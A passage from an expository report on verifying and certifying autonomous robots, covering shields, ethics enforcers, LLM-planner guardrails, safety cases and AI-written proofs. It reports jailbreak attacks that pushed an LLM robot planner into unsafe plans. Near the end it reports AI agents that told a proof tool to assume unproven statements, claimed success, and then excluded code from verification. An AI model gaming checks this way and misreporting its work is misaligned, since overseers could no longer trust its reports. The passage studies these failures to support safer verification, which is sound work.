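Speeding up would make a collision unavoidable, so the shield blocks it. A check that covered only the next second would allow it, because the collision would happen later. Designers can have the shield list the allowed actions before the learner chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, the shield can also protect people during training, when a learner tries many unsafe actions.

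### When no permitted action remains

If the model is right and the robot starts in a safe state, the shield always has at least one action to allow, because engineers removed every state without such an action when they computed the shield. The guarantee fails when something happens that the model doesn't cover. For example, if a person steps out 1 metre in front of the robot while it is moving at 2 m/s, every action leads to a bad state.

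A moving robot keeps moving even if the shield blocks every action, so designers have to specify a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible, choosing the least bad action by a ranking of harms, or handing control to a person if there is time. Verification should cover the fallback too. For instance, engineers could check that the robot never speeds up when the shield blocks every action.

They could also add the person to the model and assume that someone may step out of any door at any time. This makes the shield safer but might stop the robot from passing a door at more than walking pace, or at all. Some shields use probabilities instead and block only actions whose risk exceeds a limit. The limit has to account for how often the machine acts, because a 0.1% risk per action gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent actions.

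### Enforcing ethical rules as a robot works

A shield only removes actions, whereas ethical rules often require the robot to do something. De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcer for the rehabilitation robot with nine SLEEC rules. It works in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions used in the rules. For example, a room at 26°C or more counts as too warm.
2. The enforcer runs the rules on these conditions and works out the robot's obligations.
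3. An executor translates each obligation, such as alerting a nurse, into tasks.
4. The robot's own task manager carries out those tasks ahead of anything else it had planned.

The enforcer does not depend on how the robot chooses its ordinary actions, so designers could put it around a learned controller, although the study did not test one. They can also replace the rules while the robot is running, which would help after a successful complaint but gives an attacker another target.

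In the 750 tests, an obligation reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and at most 104 milliseconds after. This delay hardly matters for a care robot, but a car at 20 m/s would travel about 2 metres in the longest delay. To see how the method would scale, the researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. A set similar in size to the 39 rules that other researchers wrote for a car took about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

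These figures leave out the time a robot needs to reach a stable state in which it can safely change tasks. The tests also simulated the robot's sensors and actuators. The home-care robot in the earlier design spent three minutes fetching ingredients after detecting a fall, so the delay in changing tasks could matter much more than the software's delay.

The enforcer made no errors in the tests, but De Sanctis and colleagues describe three ways in which a robot could still end up behaving unacceptably and be unable to recover. It might have no rules, its rules might miss an ethical principle or one of its capabilities, or it might not carry out an obligation. They also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot. The humanoid could not yet enforce time limits, such as the five-minute limit in one of the nine rules, which tells the robot to wake a sleeping patient gently for a meal and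 alert a nurse if this does not work in time.

### Teaching a learner to follow norms

A normative supervisor can influence what the machine learns, as well as what it does afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses one during training. At each step, the supervisor translates the current state and the relevant norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations that allows for exceptions. A theorem prover then derives what follows, and the supervisor uses the result to determine whether to give the learner a penalty.

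Suppose a care robot must knock before entering a bedroom, unless the person inside has fallen. If the robot enters without knocking when the person has not fallen, the prover derives a violation and the supervisor punishes the robot. After a fall, the exception applies and the supervisor does not punish it. The designers do not have to list every combination of room, time and emergency, because the prover derives the result for each case from the norms.

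A small punishment might not deter the robot. If skipping the knock saves enough time to deliver an extra breakfast worth 10 points, and the punishment is only 4 points, a robot that maximises its total will learn to enter without knocking. Neufeld instead uses methods that treat avoiding violations and doing the task as separate objectives. For example, a designer could have the robot compare its options by violations first and breakfasts delivered second. Neufeld reports that this works with several such methods, whatever the size of the punishment.

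The word "provable" in the paper's title applies only to the verdict on each training step. A safety-critical robot may later meet a situation that never came up in training, so it would be sensible to keep a supervisor or shield running after training as well.

### Robots that plan with language models

Some robots now use a large language model to turn a spoken request into a plan. Developers can give the model a constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language, and ask it to reject actions that break them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* with questions about undesirable situations, which they generated from real scenes and hospital injury reports. They also had a program draft and amend constitutions. With the best of these, the model's answers matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time,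 more often than with no constitution or one written by people.

A constitution can cover situations that nobody has formalised, such as a robot leaving a hot pan within a toddler's reach. But there is no guarantee that the model will apply it correctly, and about one answer in six still differed from people's answers. Some of those answers may have been too cautious, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model's plans were dangerous.

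Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, put a separate guardrail called RoboGuard between the planner and the robot. It has two stages:

1. A protected language model combines general safety rules with information about the robot's surroundings and writes temporal logic formulas. For example, "do not block emergency exits" might become G ¬(parked at door 3).
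2. A planning algorithm compares the proposed plan with the formulas. If they conflict, it finds a plan that satisfies the formulas and departs as little as possible from what the user wanted.

The researchers attacked the planner with prompts designed to make it ignore its safety training. The robot carried out unsafe plans in 92% of cases without the guardrail and in fewer than 2.5% with it. The guardrail did not reduce the robot's performance on safe requests.

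The two studies measured different things, so we cannot judge which method is better by comparing 84.3% with 2.5%. The guardrail has the stronger guarantee because its second stage is exact. If it works as designed, an unsafe plan can get through only if the formulas or the information about the surroundings are wrong. But the guardrail is limited to rules that its first stage can express as formulas, so a robot could reasonably use both methods. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

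Even a rate of 2.5% is high for a safety-critical robot. If one request in 1,000 were an attack of this kind, a robot that handled 200 requests a day could carry out an unsafe plan about once every 200 days.

### What depends on perception

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be perceived correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Network verification | Safe outputs for every input in the region | The inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance |
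| Shield | The machine avoids states that make harm unavoidable, if the model is right | The machine's state and nearby obstacles |
| Ethical enforcer | The obligations follow from the rules, if the software is correct | Every condition in the rules, such as whether a patient is in pain |
| Normative supervisor in training | Correct verdicts on training steps, given the norms | The facts given to the theorem prover |
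| Constitution | Nothing, only a measured rate of agreement | The scene that the model judges |
| Temporal logic guardrail | The plan satisfies the formulas | The surroundings described to the guardrail |

Engineers can make a shield account for some errors in perception. Suppose the corridor robot's distance sensor may be wrong by up to 2 metres. If it reads 5 metres, the trolley could be anywhere from 3 to 7 metres away, and the shield should allow only actions that are safe at all of those distances. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s, holding speed is no longer safe, because a trolley 3 metres away would then be 1 metre away with the robot still moving at 2 m/s, so the robot can only slow down. The robot will be slower, but the guarantee holds as long as the error stays within 2 metres.

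This does not help if the sensor misses the trolley altogether, because the shield then has no obstacle to avoid and will let the robot speed up.

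## What evidence is enough to put such a machine into service?

The best available answer is a safety case that combines proofs about the machine's decisions with simulations, physical trials and records of its use, because neither proof nor any amount of testing a maker could afford is enough by itself. AI systems can now write many of the proofs, which makes them much cheaper to produce, but people still have to decide what to prove and check that the model used in the proofs matches the real world.

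### What a proof leaves out

The robot that sped up towards an undetected trolley was following its shield, which was correct for an empty corridor. Every proof about a physical machine depends on assumptions about its sensors, its surroundings and the people nearby. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof is still valid but no longer describes the machine.

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) goes further than most projects by proving that a model of a driving robot is safe, then generating a verified monitor and verified machine code from that model. The guarantee holds even if the robot's other software is unverified, but only if the robot moves as the model assumes and the routes it is given avoid collisions.

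A machine can badly misperceive its surroundings, as an Uber self-driving car did before a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018. The car detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her, according to the timeline reproduced in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and later as a bicycle, as unknown and as a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never established where she was going.

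Suppose engineers had correctly proved that the car brakes whenever it predicts that someone's path will cross its own. For most of those 5.6 seconds it predicted no crossing, so the proof would not have guaranteed that it braked.

Physical tests can expose this gap before anyone is hurt. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) studied a robotic arm that grasps debris in space. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the team formalised 20 requirements, used a program verifier on the grasping algorithm, and ran monitors in simulation and on a physical arm. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, adds that some requirements appeared satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the real hardware.

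### How rare must a failure be?

Regulators expect no catastrophic failure during the combined service life of all airliners of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate this life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, so the rate of catastrophic failure must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

US roads have slightly more than 10 deaths per billion miles. If self-driving cars reduced this to one, the rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 30 mph, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt that the public would accept this rate. They quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars would be a disaster in Germany, where about 3,200 people now die on the roads each year. A target 100 times better than human drivers would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, close to the standard for airliners. But more people could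 die if a regulator insisted on this target before allowing any self-driving cars, because people would keep driving in the meantime.

Testing alone cannot show that failures are this rare. Suppose a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it. If its failure rate is constant and every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it runs for another *m* hours without failing is:

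n / (n + m)

When *m* equals *n*, the chance is only one half. To have even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours, a machine would therefore need 10⁹ hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing a thousand machines day and night would still take more than a century.

Knowledge of the design can justify much more confidence than operating hours alone. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if engineers have examined a system thoroughly and are 95% confident that it has no faults, *n* hours without failure justify expecting another 10*n*. With a constant failure rate, the chance of surviving those 10*n* hours is at least 96%, however often a faulty version would fail. Without the prior confidence, the formula gives 1/11, or about 9%. Most of the improvement comes from the engineers' 95% confidence, so the result depends on how good their reasons for it are.

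Makers can also build up evidence gradually, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A small fleet might need confidence for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, which would take 10⁴ hours of testing. Ten machines could complete this in about six weeks. Experience from the first year then helps to justify the second. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and experience, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it exposes early adopters to more risk. With cars, the risk extends to pedestrians, who never chose to take part. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but this may not hold after a software update. Waymo's school bus problem, for example, appeared only after an update.

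### When part of the machine is learned

Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody understands learned components well enough to justify such prior confidence. They therefore recommend runtime enforcement by simpler components, which they call guards. For a drone that must stay inside a permitted area, an ordinary navigation system can detect that it is leaving and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, both without AI.

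A guard for a self-driving car is much harder to build because it has to detect where other people are, which usually requires machine learning. Simple emergency braking avoids some of this difficulty but covers only some crashes. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems did nothing to prevent side collisions at junctions.

Makers could use two different perception systems and hope they rarely fail together. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. But if the second system also fails in 1% of the cases where the first fails, they fail together once in a million. Nobody can establish independence by testing, and some situations are difficult for any system. For example, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged them for several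 yards. Few developers would have included such a situation in their training data or tests.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

Under the new UN rules, makers of automated cars must write a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state what is true of the machine or its surroundings, the evidence supports the most specific claims, and the argument explains why those claims together support the main one.

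For a corridor robot, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to carry medicine in one particular care home. An imaginary safety case could include:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The program always orders a stop when it believes a person is in the way | Proof | The model differs from the program |
| The sensors detect anyone within 2 metres | Physical trials | Nobody tried a person lying on the floor |
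| The robot stops within 1 metre of starting to brake | Physical trials | A wet floor |
| The robot avoids people in thousands of varied situations | Simulation, checked against trials | Simulated people behave too predictably |
| These claims remain true in service | Operating records | Staff do not report near misses |

If the sensors detect a person 2 metres away and the robot needs 1 metre to stop, it can travel at most 1 metre before it starts braking. At 1 metre per second, that allows a delay of up to one second. The table has no claim about this delay, so a reviewer should ask for one. The reviewer should also ask what happens if someone steps out less than 2 metres ahead. Writing the argument down makes such omissions easier to find.

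Operating records come too late to justify the first use, but they can show that a claim was wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least 1 metre from pedestrians. A single car that often comes closer may have a dirty sensor, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be at fault.

Researchers can also use one kind of evidence to correct another. The workshop report describes a robot that hands table legs to a person. Researchers checked it with formal verification, simulated tests and physical experiments, and used the results of one method to improve the models or requirements of the others. But there is no agreed way to combine such different evidence into a single level of confidence.

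### From a safe machine to an acceptable one

A machine can be safe and still treat people unfairly. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the safety case to cover this. The extended case's main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context, meaning that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

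The main claim depends on a claim about justice, which is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. Three further claims support the one about justice:

- **Benefit:** each group that is meant to benefit really does, and someone monitors whether this continues.
- **Harm:** the developers have identified each hazard, judged its likelihood and severity, and managed it.
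- **Autonomy:** the system does not unduly pressure or deceive people, it responds to reasons they would endorse, they can give informed consent, and they can stop it where appropriate.

Transparency supports all of these claims, because people need information about both the machine and the decisions behind it.

Porter and colleagues apply the template to an imaginary robotaxi service from a city's main railway station. A simplified version looks like this:

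| Group | Benefits | Risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Convenience, perhaps lower fares | Injury, loss of privacy | A lone passenger at night may have to share with a drunken party |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, being filmed | They cannot easily opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | They may have no say in the change |

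Those assessing justice first look for groups that bear risks without benefiting. Here that means the taxi drivers, so the city might offer them retraining or other jobs. The assessors then check whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example by being inaccessible to disabled passengers. Finally, experts and representatives of the affected groups discuss any remaining issues and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. For example, residents might agree only if the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed level.

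Formal verification can support some of the claims about harm and autonomy. Engineers could prove that the taxi's decision program always chooses a safe stop after a passenger asks for one, but they could not prove that retraining is fair compensation for a lost job.

This process should probably start before anyone buys a vehicle. *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a city that wants to replace 50 diesel buses with autonomous electric vehicles. Some lone travellers would feel safer in a vehicle of their own, while large families want to travel together. Before the purchase, the council can still choose a mix of vehicles to suit both. Afterwards, it would be tempted to write a case justifying whatever it had bought.

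Luke Munn objects that ethical principles are vague, cut off from engineering and unenforceable. Porter and colleagues reply that their template defines its terms and includes a step for trade-offs. That answers part of the objection, but enforcement still depends on regulators. None of the laws described earlier requires an ethics case. Porter and colleagues also leave open how to measure harms such as anxiety and how much harm of this kind is tolerable. A company with more money and time than the other groups could dominate the discussion, so an independent chair would help.

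### A framework for certification

A regulator also needs to know which parts of a machine to examine and how. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, divide the machine's behaviour into three layers:

| Layer | What it does | Aircraft example | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds directly to the surroundings | Autopilot | Tests, simulation, proofs about physical control |
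| Rules | Follows written rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air | Model checking, theorem proving, monitoring |
| Principles | Decides what to do in exceptional situations | Airmanship | Model checking of a rational agent |

Earlier work by some of the same researchers separated the agent from the control software. The new framework also separates the agent's ordinary rule-following from its reasoning about when to break a rule. For example, an aircraft that is about to crash should leave its permitted area if it would otherwise come down on people. The switch between these layers needs especially careful checking, because an agent that switches too easily would break rules needlessly, and one that switches too late could kill someone.

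Fisher and colleagues find that current standards rely too heavily on human interpretation to be used this way. Regulators would have to specify:

- which rules the machine must obey, what results it should achieve and what it must never do
- which rules take priority, and when the machine may break one
- how much work the machine must handle
- what each component must do, as well as the whole machine.

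The third item prevents an air traffic control program from keeping aircraft apart by grounding them all.

To find these requirements, regulators could start with how they license people, examining what they test, what they take for granted, which laws apply, and how the controls are designed for a human operator. A written exam is a poor test for software, which could store the answers without being able to apply them, so examiners would need scenarios or formal verification instead. Pilot licensing also relies on a lot of common sense, such as knowing that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts and that losing a wing is a serious problem.

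This is a sensible starting point for aircraft and cars, but less so for a care robot, because relatives need no licence to remind someone to take medicine. Machines can also fail in ways that people rarely do, such as misreading a road sign because of a small sticker, and regulators would need to add requirements for those failures.

### What the reviews call unsolved

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) puts requirements first. People expect a human to act reasonably, but nobody knows how to write "reasonable" as a complete set of requirements for a machine.

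Even a numerical target needs a lot of interpretation. Leahy and colleagues give one of less than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Suppose engineers allow the camera to cause a third of these accidents, or one per three million hours. If one missed vehicle in 100 leads to an accident, the camera may miss a vehicle no more than once every 30,000 hours. But the engineers need good evidence for the one-in-100 figure, which could change with traffic or with an update to the planning software.

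It is also unclear what a machine should do once its assumptions fail. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but somebody must decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain conditions or stop driving. The machine may also meet situations that its designers never imagined and so could not model.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* examines similar problems through 11 case studies. It lists scale as a difficulty in both verifying neural networks and engineering whole systems, which combine many parts with different kinds of guarantee. An overall accuracy figure for perception can also mislead, because some errors matter more than others. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign matters much less than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

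The report's roadmap puts standard forms of evidence within the next ten years, reusable patterns for safety cases in 10 to 20 years, and broad regulatory acceptance more than 20 years away. The UN driving rules will allow approvals much sooner, so authorities will have to judge safety cases while many of these problems remain unsolved. Dennis and Fisher contributed to both reviews, so the agreement between them is not entirely independent, though the first group also included people from Renault, Thales and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

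### Has AI made proof cheap?

Until recently, the work of writing proofs was a major obstacle to formal verification. Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel. Its 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 for each line of code. After the developers added one feature, reverifying the kernel took about a person-year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that developers have mostly reserved formal verification for a few critical components, such as kernels and cryptography.

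AI systems suit this work because a conventional program can check the proofs they write, so nobody has to trust the AI. Donaldson found that the best models of late 2025 were much better at this than earlier ones. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 77,700 lines of security software, most of it written by AI agents. A verification tool proved 49,280 small statements about the code. One encryption module took about six hours of human supervision, while a comparable module had taken a junior developer about six weeks. This is roughly one-fortieth of the human work, or one-twentieth when review and preparation are included.

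That is only one comparison. For this module, the proof rules out errors such as overflow but does not show that the encryption is correct. Still, the saving is large, and newer models are stronger than the ones Philipp used. Proofs that take less work would also make it easier to verify a machine again after a successful complaint. AI could also help with problems too large for model checking, by writing general arguments like the one that covers any number of tasks under Asimov's laws.

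Robot software may benefit less than these results suggest. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that earlier tests of AI-written proofs mostly left out programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, which are common in robots. Making proofs cheaper also does not make it cheaper to test brakes and cameras.

A proof can also be correct but leave out a necessary requirement. One of Philipp's agents wrote software for secure connections and swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The tool proved every statement about the program, and the connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the software communicated with an independent program. No proof had covered the order of the fields because nobody had specified it.

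The agents sometimes evaded the checks as well. When one agent could not prove some statements, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification instead. Reviewers therefore have to read what the tool proved, what it assumed and what it left out. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly says that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. It still concludes that verification is now worth the effort because it makes AI-written code usable.

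AI can also help write specifications. *Specula* (2026) presents a system whose agents write formal specifications for existing software and check the software against them without human help. This works best where code and documents show what the programmers intended, but code and documents are a much poorer guide to what a care robot should do when someone refuses help.

An AI system could quickly prove that the home-care robot follows its original rule about falls, but the robot would still fail to call for help when a person was unconscious. The AI system could also suggest cases the people who wrote the rule had missed, such as someone who refuses help and then passes out. Whether the robot should override a conscious person's refusal depends on how much that person's independence matters compared with their safety. The people who will live with the robot should have a say in that decision,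 and the maker should be accountable for it.
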